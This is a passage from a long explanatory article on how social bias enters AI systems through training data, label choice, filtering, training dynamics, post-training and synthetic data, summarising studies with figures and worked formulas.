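R² is 1 if the line predicts every role perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average each time. For one CLIP model it was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photographs represented women and men. For two versions of Stable Diffusion it was 0.63 and 0.64. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the data predict 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias.

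This is good evidence that simple counts in the data matter a great deal, but the percentage describes variation between roles, not how much of the gap the data cause for any one role. A model that doubled every imbalance in its data would still fit a straight line perfectly, so R² can't show whether a model exaggerates what it learned. Some of the unexplained variation may come from indirect links, where a word gains a gender association from other words that often appear with it. The data also match Stable Diffusion less closely, because its developers trained it on parts of a larger, related collection.

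The same analysis was inconclusive for race because each role had too few images of people who weren't white. Poor coverage can therefore prevent researchers from measuring other kinds of bias.

Two studies cited by Girrbach and colleagues found that bias increased with more data from the same source. Both studies, one by Birhane and colleagues and the other by Al Sahili and colleagues, examined a later, larger LAION collection with 2 billion image-text pairs. In the study by Birhane and colleagues, the increase included labelling Black and Latino men as "criminal".

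### Labels and proxies

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found measurement bias in a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had the algorithm's scores and the health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients treated at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone else above the 55th.

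The algorithm did not use race as an input. Yet at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The cause was the label, because the programme was for people with complex health needs but the algorithm predicted what a patient would cost in the following year. Its scores were well calibrated for cost, and about equally so for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the scores only against recorded costs would therefore have found little wrong.

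Cost was a poor proxy for illness because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as difficulties with transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

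Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. For each model, they looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black share of this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
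| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. It also selected fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a health system whose main aim is to save money. Choosing a label therefore partly means deciding what the programme is for.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to replace the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

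The study's widely quoted estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent comes from a simulation. It used patients' actual health to replace healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. A real model has to predict health in advance, so the 26.7 per cent in the table better indicates what changing the label alone can achieve. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it understates Black patients' needs if doctors overlook more illness in them.

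The doctors who made the final decisions corrected the scores only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent there would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues see the same fault in policing algorithms that predict recorded crime. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 residents commit an offence in each of two neighbourhoods, and that police, who patrol the second more heavily, arrest 20 of the offenders in the first and 40 in the second. A model trained on these arrests will rate residents of the second neighbourhood as twice as risky. Several more years of arrest records would make that estimate more precise but no more accurate. In the hospital, laboratory tests and diagnoses offered other measures of illness, but police have no list of the offenders they failed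 to catch, so a better label is harder to find.

Human annotators can introduce measurement bias when they respond to how someone writes instead of what the person means. Suppose a company pays annotators to mark offensive posts, and most of these annotators don't know African American English. They may mistake a friendly greeting between two speakers of the dialect for an insult. A classifier trained on their labels will learn to treat features of the dialect as signs of abuse. Hiring more annotators with the same background would not help, because they would tend to make the same mistake, and a majority vote could overrule the few who understood the greeting. Annotators who know the dialect would label these posts more accurately.

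### Filters

Developers often use such a classifier to decide what enters the training data, so mistakes by one group of annotators can remove text from a corpus of billions of words. Quality filters can have similar effects, even when nobody intends them to judge people. Some score a page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles or pages that Reddit users have linked to. Guilbeault and colleagues cite studies suggesting that Wikipedia editors and Reddit users are disproportionately male, so these reference texts also have a coverage problem.

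Lucy and colleagues applied ten filters from earlier language-model projects to pages from the websites in their collection. One was a set of rules from the developers of Gopher, a 2021 language model, which discard pages for reasons such as unusual length, repetition, too many symbols or too few common English words. The rates at which these rules removed pages varied widely by topic and occupation, but much less by region:

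| | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Occupation or role | Counsellors, 16% | Jewellery designers, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Some of this filtering is reasonable. Lucy and colleagues read pages from topics that filters often remove and found many that listed product names and had probably relied on pictures. A language model may learn little from such a list. But a fashion designer's site can also contain ordinary writing about the work, and rules based on a page's form don't account for the value of that writing.

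Lucy and colleagues found that filters that identify English can remove English text from parts of the world where English isn't the main language, because they treat each page as having only one language. They may therefore reject a page that mixes English with another language, even though it contains English text the developer wants.

Lucy and colleagues did not compare removal rates by race or gender because few people state either on their websites. Differences in removal rates between topics and occupations are therefore only indirect evidence of unequal treatment. They cite Gururangan and colleagues (2022), who found that quality filters can disadvantage writing by minority groups.

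OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator. The company set the filter to catch nearly all harmful images, even if that meant removing many acceptable ones. The filter removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the other produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filter itself may have been biased.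 The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for a later model, names both possibilities again.

The captions seem to have changed much less than the pictures of chief executives. If the captions had mentioned "woman" and "man" equally often before filtering, they would afterwards mention "woman" about 91 times for every 100 mentions of "man". Either the filter removed pictures of women much more often in some categories than in others, or the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

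OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had removed most often. In its own example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats but three quarters of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog twice during training restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image was

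w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each one left should count four times. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple because the aim was to identify broad kinds of image that had become too rare, and a more powerful classifier might have learned the filter's exact rule instead.

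After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1 per cent of their original values. Running more images through the same filter would not have corrected the imbalance. OpenAI could correct it because it still had the unfiltered data for comparison, but outside developers who receive an already filtered corpus don't have that data. Reweighting can't restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely.

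OpenAI aimed only to undo the effect of the filter, so a model trained on the reweighted data would still tend to show more men than women as chief executives. A filter meant to remove a harmful association can also make coverage worse. For example, deleting every image in LAION-400M with a crime word in its caption would weaken the association between Middle Eastern people and crime. But it would also delete images of Middle Eastern people at about three times the average rate, and the dataset already contains few of them.

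## How training can add to the bias in the data

Bias amplification occurs when a model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data. It was one possible explanation for why OpenAI's filtered image generator produced almost only men for "a ceo". *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that a model that gives a label to women and men at very different rates doesn't amplify bias if the training data contain the same difference.

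### Small groups count for little in an average

Most training methods adjust a model to reduce its average error over all the examples. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 examples come from group a and 50 from group b. Then

average error = 0.95 × (error on a) + 0.05 × (error on b).

With 950 examples from group a and 50 from group b, lowering the error rate for group a by one percentage point removes 9.5 mistakes, while lowering it for group b by ten points removes only 5. If the model can't do both, training will favour group a. It will even raise the error rate for group b, as long as the increase is less than 19 times the reduction for group a.

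The damage is greatest when the same clue points to different answers in the two groups. If group a makes up 95 per cent of the data, and a clue always points to the right answer in group a and the wrong one in group b, a model that relies on that clue alone is 95 per cent accurate overall but wrong about everyone in group b.

A large enough model can learn a separate rule for each group, but this may take much longer. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a model trained on everyone can end up very close to one that has learned only the majority's traits, and they derive a lower bound on the additional training required. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports an experiment with coloured digits, in which most examples of each digit had one colour and the rest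 had others. Rebalancing the training data helped more as the majority grew, up to 99 per cent.

### Choosing the most likely answer

Suppose that 70 per cent of the cooking pictures in a dataset show women, and that a model cannot tell from a picture whether the cook is a woman or a man. A model that always answers "woman" is right 70 per cent of the time, while one that answers "woman" for a random 70 per cent of pictures and "man" for the rest is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The most accurate strategy therefore raises the share of women from 70 per cent in the data to 100 per cent in the predictions.

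Real pictures usually contain some evidence. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how the exaggeration depends on it, assuming that each feature follows a bell curve and that the features are independent once the answer is known. Let p be the share of women in the data, and d the distance between women's and men's average features, measured in standard deviations. The most accurate possible classifier then answers "woman" in this share of cases:

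1 − (1−p) × Φ(β + d/2) − p × Φ(β − d/2), with β = −ln[p/(1−p)] / d.

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For p = 0.7, the formula gives these results:

| Distance d | Share of "woman" answers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| Close to 0 | 100% |

There is almost no amplification when the evidence is clear, but it grows quickly as the evidence gets worse. Leino and colleagues prove that removing this kind of amplification always makes the predictions less accurate. However, it arises only when a system has to give a single answer. A model that has correctly learned the probability of 0.7 can report that number, or choose its answers at random in that proportion, without amplifying the bias.

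### Too much weight on weak clues

Amplification can also occur when both answers are equally common. A simple classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted evidence. Some features are strong clues, while weak ones are only slightly more common with one answer than the other. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Leino and colleagues found that it gives weak features too much weight when it has too few examples. If most of the weak features point to the same answer, the classifier gives that answer too often.

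An experiment with artificial data showed that training can add bias. Each of the two answers was correct for half the examples. The data had one strong feature for each answer and 1,000 weak features, nearly all of which pointed to the same answer. The trained classifier gave that answer 24 percentage points too often. In similar tests, the excess shrank as the number of training examples grew, and some other training methods produced less of it from the same kind of data.

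The same amplification occurred with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that people had labelled as attractive or not. The more common label applied to 50.4 per cent of the pictures, but a neural network gave it 7.7 percentage points too often. Removing the weak features reduced the excess to 0.2 points and slightly improved accuracy, so correcting this form of amplification need not reduce accuracy. These experiments measured how often a classifier gives a particular label, not how it treats groups. The error becomes a social bias if the label names a group, such as "woman", or if the weak features are more common in one group.

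More data should help with this fault, and *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained on between a tenth and all of a standard dataset. Above a certain size, amplification fell as the amount of training data grew. But it was also low with very little data, because a model can't exaggerate a pattern that it hasn't learned.

### How much amplification do models show?

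Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, were the first to measure amplification. They trained a model on imSitu, a collection of pictures of activities, to predict both the activity and who was doing it. For 212 activities, they compared men's share of the people in the training data with men's share in the model's predictions for new pictures. Some of the differences were large:

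| Activity | Men in training data | Men in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40% | 12% |
| Tuning | 88% | 100% |

On average, the share of the already more common gender rose by 5.0 percentage points, and by 3.6 points in a second, object-recognition task. Only 46 per cent of the activities showed any amplification. Amplification was stronger, at 7.2 points, where one gender made up more than 70 per cent of the training examples. The model could have used the activity as evidence of the person's gender, which fits the cooking example above, but Zhao and colleagues did not test which mechanism was responsible.

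For models that generate images from text, part of the apparent amplification comes from the way researchers measure it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, had Stable Diffusion produce pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. For each occupation they calculated

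amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Women made up 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 per cent of those the model generated, so amplification was 40 − 25, or 15 points.

However, the prompts did not mention gender, while more than half of the captions did. Captions also tend to mention it when it is unexpected. They did so for 68 per cent of female mechanics but only 30 per cent of male ones. Among the engineers whose captions did not mention gender, just 10 per cent were women, the same as in the generated pictures. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts:

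| Training pictures in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

When they used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions that didn't mention gender. This is strong evidence that the first figure is too high, though some amplification remains unexplained, especially for two of the four prompts. The lower figure doesn't change the results for a user who asks for "an engineer" and gets a woman one time in ten. A mismatch between captions and prompts also can't explain the result of Zhao and colleagues, because their training and test pictures came from the same collection.

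Text models can follow their training data closely and still exaggerate its bias. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared OLMo 7B, a language model with public training data, with a sample of the text it had learned from. Before post-training, the gender proportions in the model's output closely followed those in the text across occupations, but the model under-represented women even more than the text did in every occupation.

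### What preference ratings and post-training change

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns from the scores of a reward model, a separate model that predicts people's ratings. Any bias in those scores can therefore influence the language model, even if the original corpus did not contain that bias.

According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading reward models give higher scores to text that contradicts stereotypes about race and religion, but also to text that confirms stereotypes about gender and professions. These opposite biases can cancel out, making the overall score look neutral. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

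Reward models also tend to give lower scores to text in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4 per cent less accurate on such text and steered conversations towards mainstream white English. The people who rate the answers may be part of the cause, but *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that little is known about who they are for most preference datasets.

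In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to a version that contradicts the stereotype. In a small OLMo 2 model, this preference rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining. Post-training then changed it only modestly, and the direction differed between models. The average preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14 per cent in OLMo 2 but fell by 9 per cent in Llama 3.2.

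Tests of what models write show larger changes. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports an experiment in which versions of OLMo 3 were given only the occupation and education of invented people and wrote stories about them. Each stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. The example answers used in the first of these stages contained only 7.7 per cent more female than male words, too small a difference to explain the change. Later stages also used other data and rewards, which may have contributed.

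These results need not conflict. Yahia and colleagues measured the probabilities of fixed sentences in models with up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Post-training could change a model's answers considerably without changing most of those probabilities.

### Bias that appears only in indirect tests

If post-training mainly changes a model's answers, the model may reject a stereotype when asked about it but still apply it elsewhere. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They gave the models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the speakers were like, without mentioning race.

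When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". For speakers of African American English, its strongest associations included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for them in hypothetical murder cases. Training on human feedback widened the gap between how models described African Americans when asked directly and how they judged speakers of the dialect.

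Newer models still show dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on 2,019 pairs of tweets. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English. All three models rated that version less favourably on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The differences generally grew when the models saw both versions together, by an average of 52 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for hiring tools that rank applicants against each other.

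Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, whereas Kondapally and colleagues added a label to a tweet that the model was already judging. When models rated the tweets one at a time, the label reduced the bias in two of the three models.

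Other indirect tests use word associations. *Could you be wrong* (2025) summarises research in which Bai and colleagues asked models to match names such as John and Sara with words such as "professional" and "kitchen". Most models that passed direct tests of bias still produced stereotyped matches.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, so both versions had the same pretraining data. The model agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits in 49.6 per cent of cases before post-training and 8.1 per cent after. But when it had to match "black" and "white" with such words, the share of matches that put "black" with the negative ones rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. A model with no preference would score about 50 per cent on the matching task.

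Another result makes it doubtful that post-training had turned open racism into hidden racism. When Sun and colleagues replaced the two colour words with names typical of Black and white Americans, the figure for the post-trained model was only 38.5 per cent, below the neutral level. They also found that a smaller Llama 3 model, after post-training, mostly represented "black" and "white" in these tasks as colours. Sun and colleagues argue that the model therefore fails to activate its safeguards against racial bias. Making it represent the words as races reduced the stereotyped matches from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Still, some of the 91.4 per cent may reflect the use of black as a symbol of evil rather than a judgement about Black people, a problem the dialect experiments don't have.

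Post-training may also suppress insults more than flattering stereotypes. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on sentences with a blank for a group's name. In the sentences about race, the models refused 13.6 per cent of the negative ones but only 3.4 per cent of the positive ones. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before answering reduces indirect bias in some cases.

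### Hiring tests with the opposite result

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested how 14 language models screen job applications and found that only one favoured white people and men, as employers have in many experiments. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or white name, and most also judged pairs that differed by gender. The table shows whose applications each model accepted more often, and by how many percentage points.

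| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | Women, 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the bias and then, as methods improved, brought models closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, but GLM-5.1, a recent model from another company, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points. Comparing different models also can't separate the effect of post-training from that of new pretraining data. The OLMo 3 experiment followed one model through successive training stages, so it is better evidence that post-training can push a model towards women. However, it tested stories, not hiring decisions.

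A preference for women also appears outside the United States. In a Japanese experiment reported in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave significantly higher scores to applicants with female names. But this preference may not extend to pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, yet recommended paying her less. For some models, the gap was about 11 cents in the dollar.

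The older pattern hasn't disappeared. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 job postings and found that most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. They asked the models which of two equally qualified candidates to call back, a man or a woman, while Gao and colleagues had models judge each application separately. The choice of method may affect the result, as it did with the tweets, but neither study tested both. For now, an employer can't infer the direction of a model's bias from the model's age or from tests on a different task.

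### Would a perfectly balanced dataset solve the problem?

One way to test the claim that bias is only a problem in the data is to imagine a dataset with correct labels and equal numbers of women and men, overall and in every activity.

A dataset with equal numbers of women and men would stop the training average from favouring one gender just because it has more examples, but smaller groups could still have little influence on that average. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 faces, half of them women's and half of them darker-skinned. It could still include 450 lighter-skinned women and only 50 darker-skinned women, along with 50 lighter-skinned men and 450 darker-skinned men. A developer also has to balance the combinations, which is possible only for groups that someone has recorded.

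Balancing the data removes the exaggeration that comes from choosing the most likely answer. With equal numbers of female and male cooks, "woman" is no longer the better guess, and Leino and colleagues' formula gives exactly 50 per cent. But gradient descent still produced a large bias from the weak features in their artificial data, which were also evenly divided. Avoiding this bias takes more examples or a different training method.

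A balanced dataset can also contain a misleading clue that nobody has labelled. *DPA* (2024) describes an experiment with four groups of 288 pictures, showing women or men with or without a sink. The researchers changed single pixels to create a hidden link between gender and sinks, and the trained model predicted men more often for pictures with sinks and women more often for those without. Because the researchers planted the clue, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. One could reasonably call the changed pixels a fault in the data, and could likewise count biased preference ratings as data.

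The same data can produce different biases, so the claim fails even on this broad definition. In the cooking example, the system predicts women in 70 or 100 per cent of cases, depending only on how it chooses its answers. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a language model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. The models' overall bias scores on one test differed by up to 4 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.

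## What synthetic data take from the model that generates them

Bias inheritance occurs when a student model acquires the bias of the model that generated its training data. It can happen even when the student's training adds no bias of its own. If a generator writes biographies in which nine out of ten engineers are men, a student that learns from them perfectly will also predict that most engineers are men.

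### How developers make synthetic data

Some developers fit a generator to a real dataset. For example, a hospital that can't share its patients' records might fit a statistical model to them and use it to generate artificial records. The model would capture patterns such as how common each diagnosis is at each age. The generator can also be a neural network, such as a diffusion model, which can generate both tables and images.

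Generators of this kind usually need a lot of real data from the same field. A language model can work from much less, because it has already learned about the subject from other text. A developer can put a few dozen rows of a table into a prompt and ask for thousands more. Researchers also have language models invent people, known as personas, to stand in for survey respondents or product testers.

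Developers often have a language model rewrite web pages for pretraining. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the model rewrites each page as an article in the style of Wikipedia. The new versions average 708 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,243 for the originals, so the model leaves a good deal out. If it drops details about some people more often than about others, the new corpus will cover those people less well than the web did. Developers also use machine translation. The training data for Indian languages described in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) include machine translations of English Wikimedia text. These translations add text in each language, but people writing in English chose the subjects.

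In post-training, a teacher model may write code, answers to users' questions or worked solutions to maths problems, and a student model learns to imitate them. Researchers call this distillation.

Recent technical reports describe rewriting on a large scale. The data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Arcee's language model Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the full mixture contained 20 trillion tokens, so synthetic text would make up about two fifths of it if all of it were included. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes rephrasing "at scale", for a pool of about 27 trillion tokens.

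Developers also train on each other's data. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the report on the language model of that name, about 70 per cent of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from a collection that NVIDIA released. Any bias in such a collection can reach other developers' models.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) got its best results from mixtures of real and synthetic text. The best synthetic share was about 12.5 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 25 per cent for one with 6 billion, though 25 per cent was the largest share tested at that size.

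### Where bias enters

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, generators and source texts for rewriting to see how each affects the model trained on the result. Each can also introduce bias. The generator contributes what it learned from its own data and training, and the prompt adds the developer's wording and any examples. The developer also decides how to sample from the generator and which outputs to keep, and both decisions can change the balance between groups.

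Sampling can do this even if the generator itself stays exactly the same. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. An option with original probability p gets the new probability

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options).

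Suppose a model writing about an engineer chooses "he" with a probability of 70 per cent and "she" with a probability of 30 per cent. Developers often lower the temperature to get more predictable text. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of "he" to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84 per cent.

| Temperature | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
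| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature close to 0, the program always picks the most likely option, like the classifier that answered "woman" for every cooking picture. With more than two groups, the smallest loses the largest proportion of its share. At a temperature of 0.5, a split of 60, 30 and 10 per cent becomes 78, 20 and 2 per cent.

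The calculation is this simple only when a single token determines gender. If the model picks a name first, the result depends on how the probability is spread over the names. Suppose that 14 men's names have a probability of 5 per cent each and two women's names have 15 per cent each, so that men's names total 70 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, women's names come up 56 per cent of the time, because each of them is more likely than any single man's name. A developer therefore has to count the men and women in the output and can't assume that a low temperature favours the majority.

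Selecting synthetic data works much like filtering raw data. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men, and an automatic scorer keeps 45 per cent of the women's and 60 per cent of the men's. Women then make up 43 per cent of the remaining 1,050. A strict filter leaves a raw corpus noticeably smaller, but a developer can generate more synthetic data to replace what was discarded, so the removal can't be detected from the dataset's size.

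### From generated biographies to salaries

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how training on synthetic text affects a model. They had Llama-3.1-8B write short biographies of people in six professions, including nurse and software engineer. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the same model on 3,600 biographies each time, of which 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent were synthetic and the rest real.

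Six kinds of prompt were designed to produce biased text. Some told the model to write as a person of a given age, gender and culture, and some gave it only a name that suggests a background. A seventh, neutral kind gave no hint of gender.

Li and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model to identify the professions in new biographies, half of them about women. Adding synthetic text made the model more accurate for men and less accurate for women, whatever the kind of prompt. They describe this as a widening gap, but in their charts the gap narrows, because the model is always more accurate for women, at roughly 84 to 87 per cent compared with 80 to 82 per cent for men.

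The salary test fits their description better. After training on synthetic text, the model recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but the increase was larger for men, whose recommended salaries were already higher. This happened with five of the six kinds of biased prompt.

These effects may be larger than those in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues deliberately asked for biased text. The mixture also stayed the same size, so adding synthetic text meant including fewer real biographies, which could account for part of the change.

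The neutral prompts are closer to what a developer might write, and with them the model produced more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture. Yet when Li and colleagues asked for hiring recommendations among candidates of different genders and cultures, the neutral biographies led to the largest disparities. Li and colleagues attribute this to the unequal numbers of women and men. But a shortage of women can't be the reason, so the way the biographies described people may also have mattered. The builder of the hiring model had a similar problem when he added more women to his data without changing how the raters judged them.

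In a second experiment, the model answered opinion surveys as if it came from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. As the share of these answers in its training data grew, the fine-tuned model got worse at tasks closely related to bias, such as detecting misogyny. On less closely related tasks, such as detecting hate speech in general, it usually improved when 10 or 20 per cent of the data was synthetic. A developer who tested it only on the less closely related tasks would conclude that the synthetic data had helped.

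Li and colleagues also ran a larger test with GPT-4o-mini, replacing half of 89,600 real biographies with synthetic ones. This time the model raised its recommended salaries for women, lowered them for men, and recommended fewer men for jobs. They suggest that post-training had already made GPT-4o-mini favour women and that its own text strengthened the tendency. That would fit the hiring tests in which several models preferred women. It also means that nobody can predict the direction of inherited bias from the history of discrimination without testing the generator.

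### Biased examples in the prompt

A generator with little bias of its own can still copy bias from the examples in its prompt. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe this with an approximate formula. In simplified form, for the share of a group in the generated table, it is

generated share ≈ (1 − α) × (share the model would produce without examples) + α × (share in the examples),

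where α, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the examples. Suppose that a model left to itself makes 10 per cent of the people in a table Black, that half of the people in the examples are Black, and that α is 0.75. The generated share is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50, or 40 per cent.

Recasens and colleagues use the formula as a conceptual model and don't estimate α. They measured how the output changed when they changed the examples. They gave four open language models, with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, between 20 and 80 example rows and generated 5,000 new rows in each setting. As they raised the share of Black people in the examples, the share in the generated rows rose roughly linearly in all four models. The more examples they gave, the more closely the output followed them.

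Developers include more examples because this usually makes the output more realistic, but if the examples are skewed, adding more also makes the output more skewed. Even examples chosen without bias can be skewed, because 80 rows are a small sample. Recasens and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 80 rows from a real census dataset and compared the shares of high earners in two groups. In 95 per cent of the sets, the gap was between about 4 and 37 percentage points. A developer who happened to draw an extreme set and used it to generate all the data could reproduce that chance gap across thousands of rows.

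Asking for equal numbers of women and men doesn't solve this. In another test, Recasens and colleagues requested a balanced table and gave the models examples in which half of the men had high incomes. They varied only the share of high earners among the women. Among the generated women, that share rose and fell with the share in the examples, while among the generated men it stayed close to half. The link between examples and output was strongest in Qwen-70B, the largest of the four models.

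The models also copied patterns that appear only when race and gender are considered together. Suppose 60 per cent of Black women and white men in a table have high incomes, but only 30 per cent of white women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 45 per cent for women, men, Black people and white people, so an auditor who checks gender and race separately will find no gap. Recasens and colleagues built examples with this kind of pattern, and Granite-8B reproduced it more clearly as the number of examples grew. They warn that someone who contributes examples to a shared system could plant such a pattern on purpose.

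### Invented people

When a prompt says nothing about a person's background, the model generating the data has to supply it. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the answers to 826 personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to fit each set of answers, including the person's gender, race and sexual orientation. They repeated this ten times with each model. The table gives the average shares.

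| Model | Women | White | Black | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
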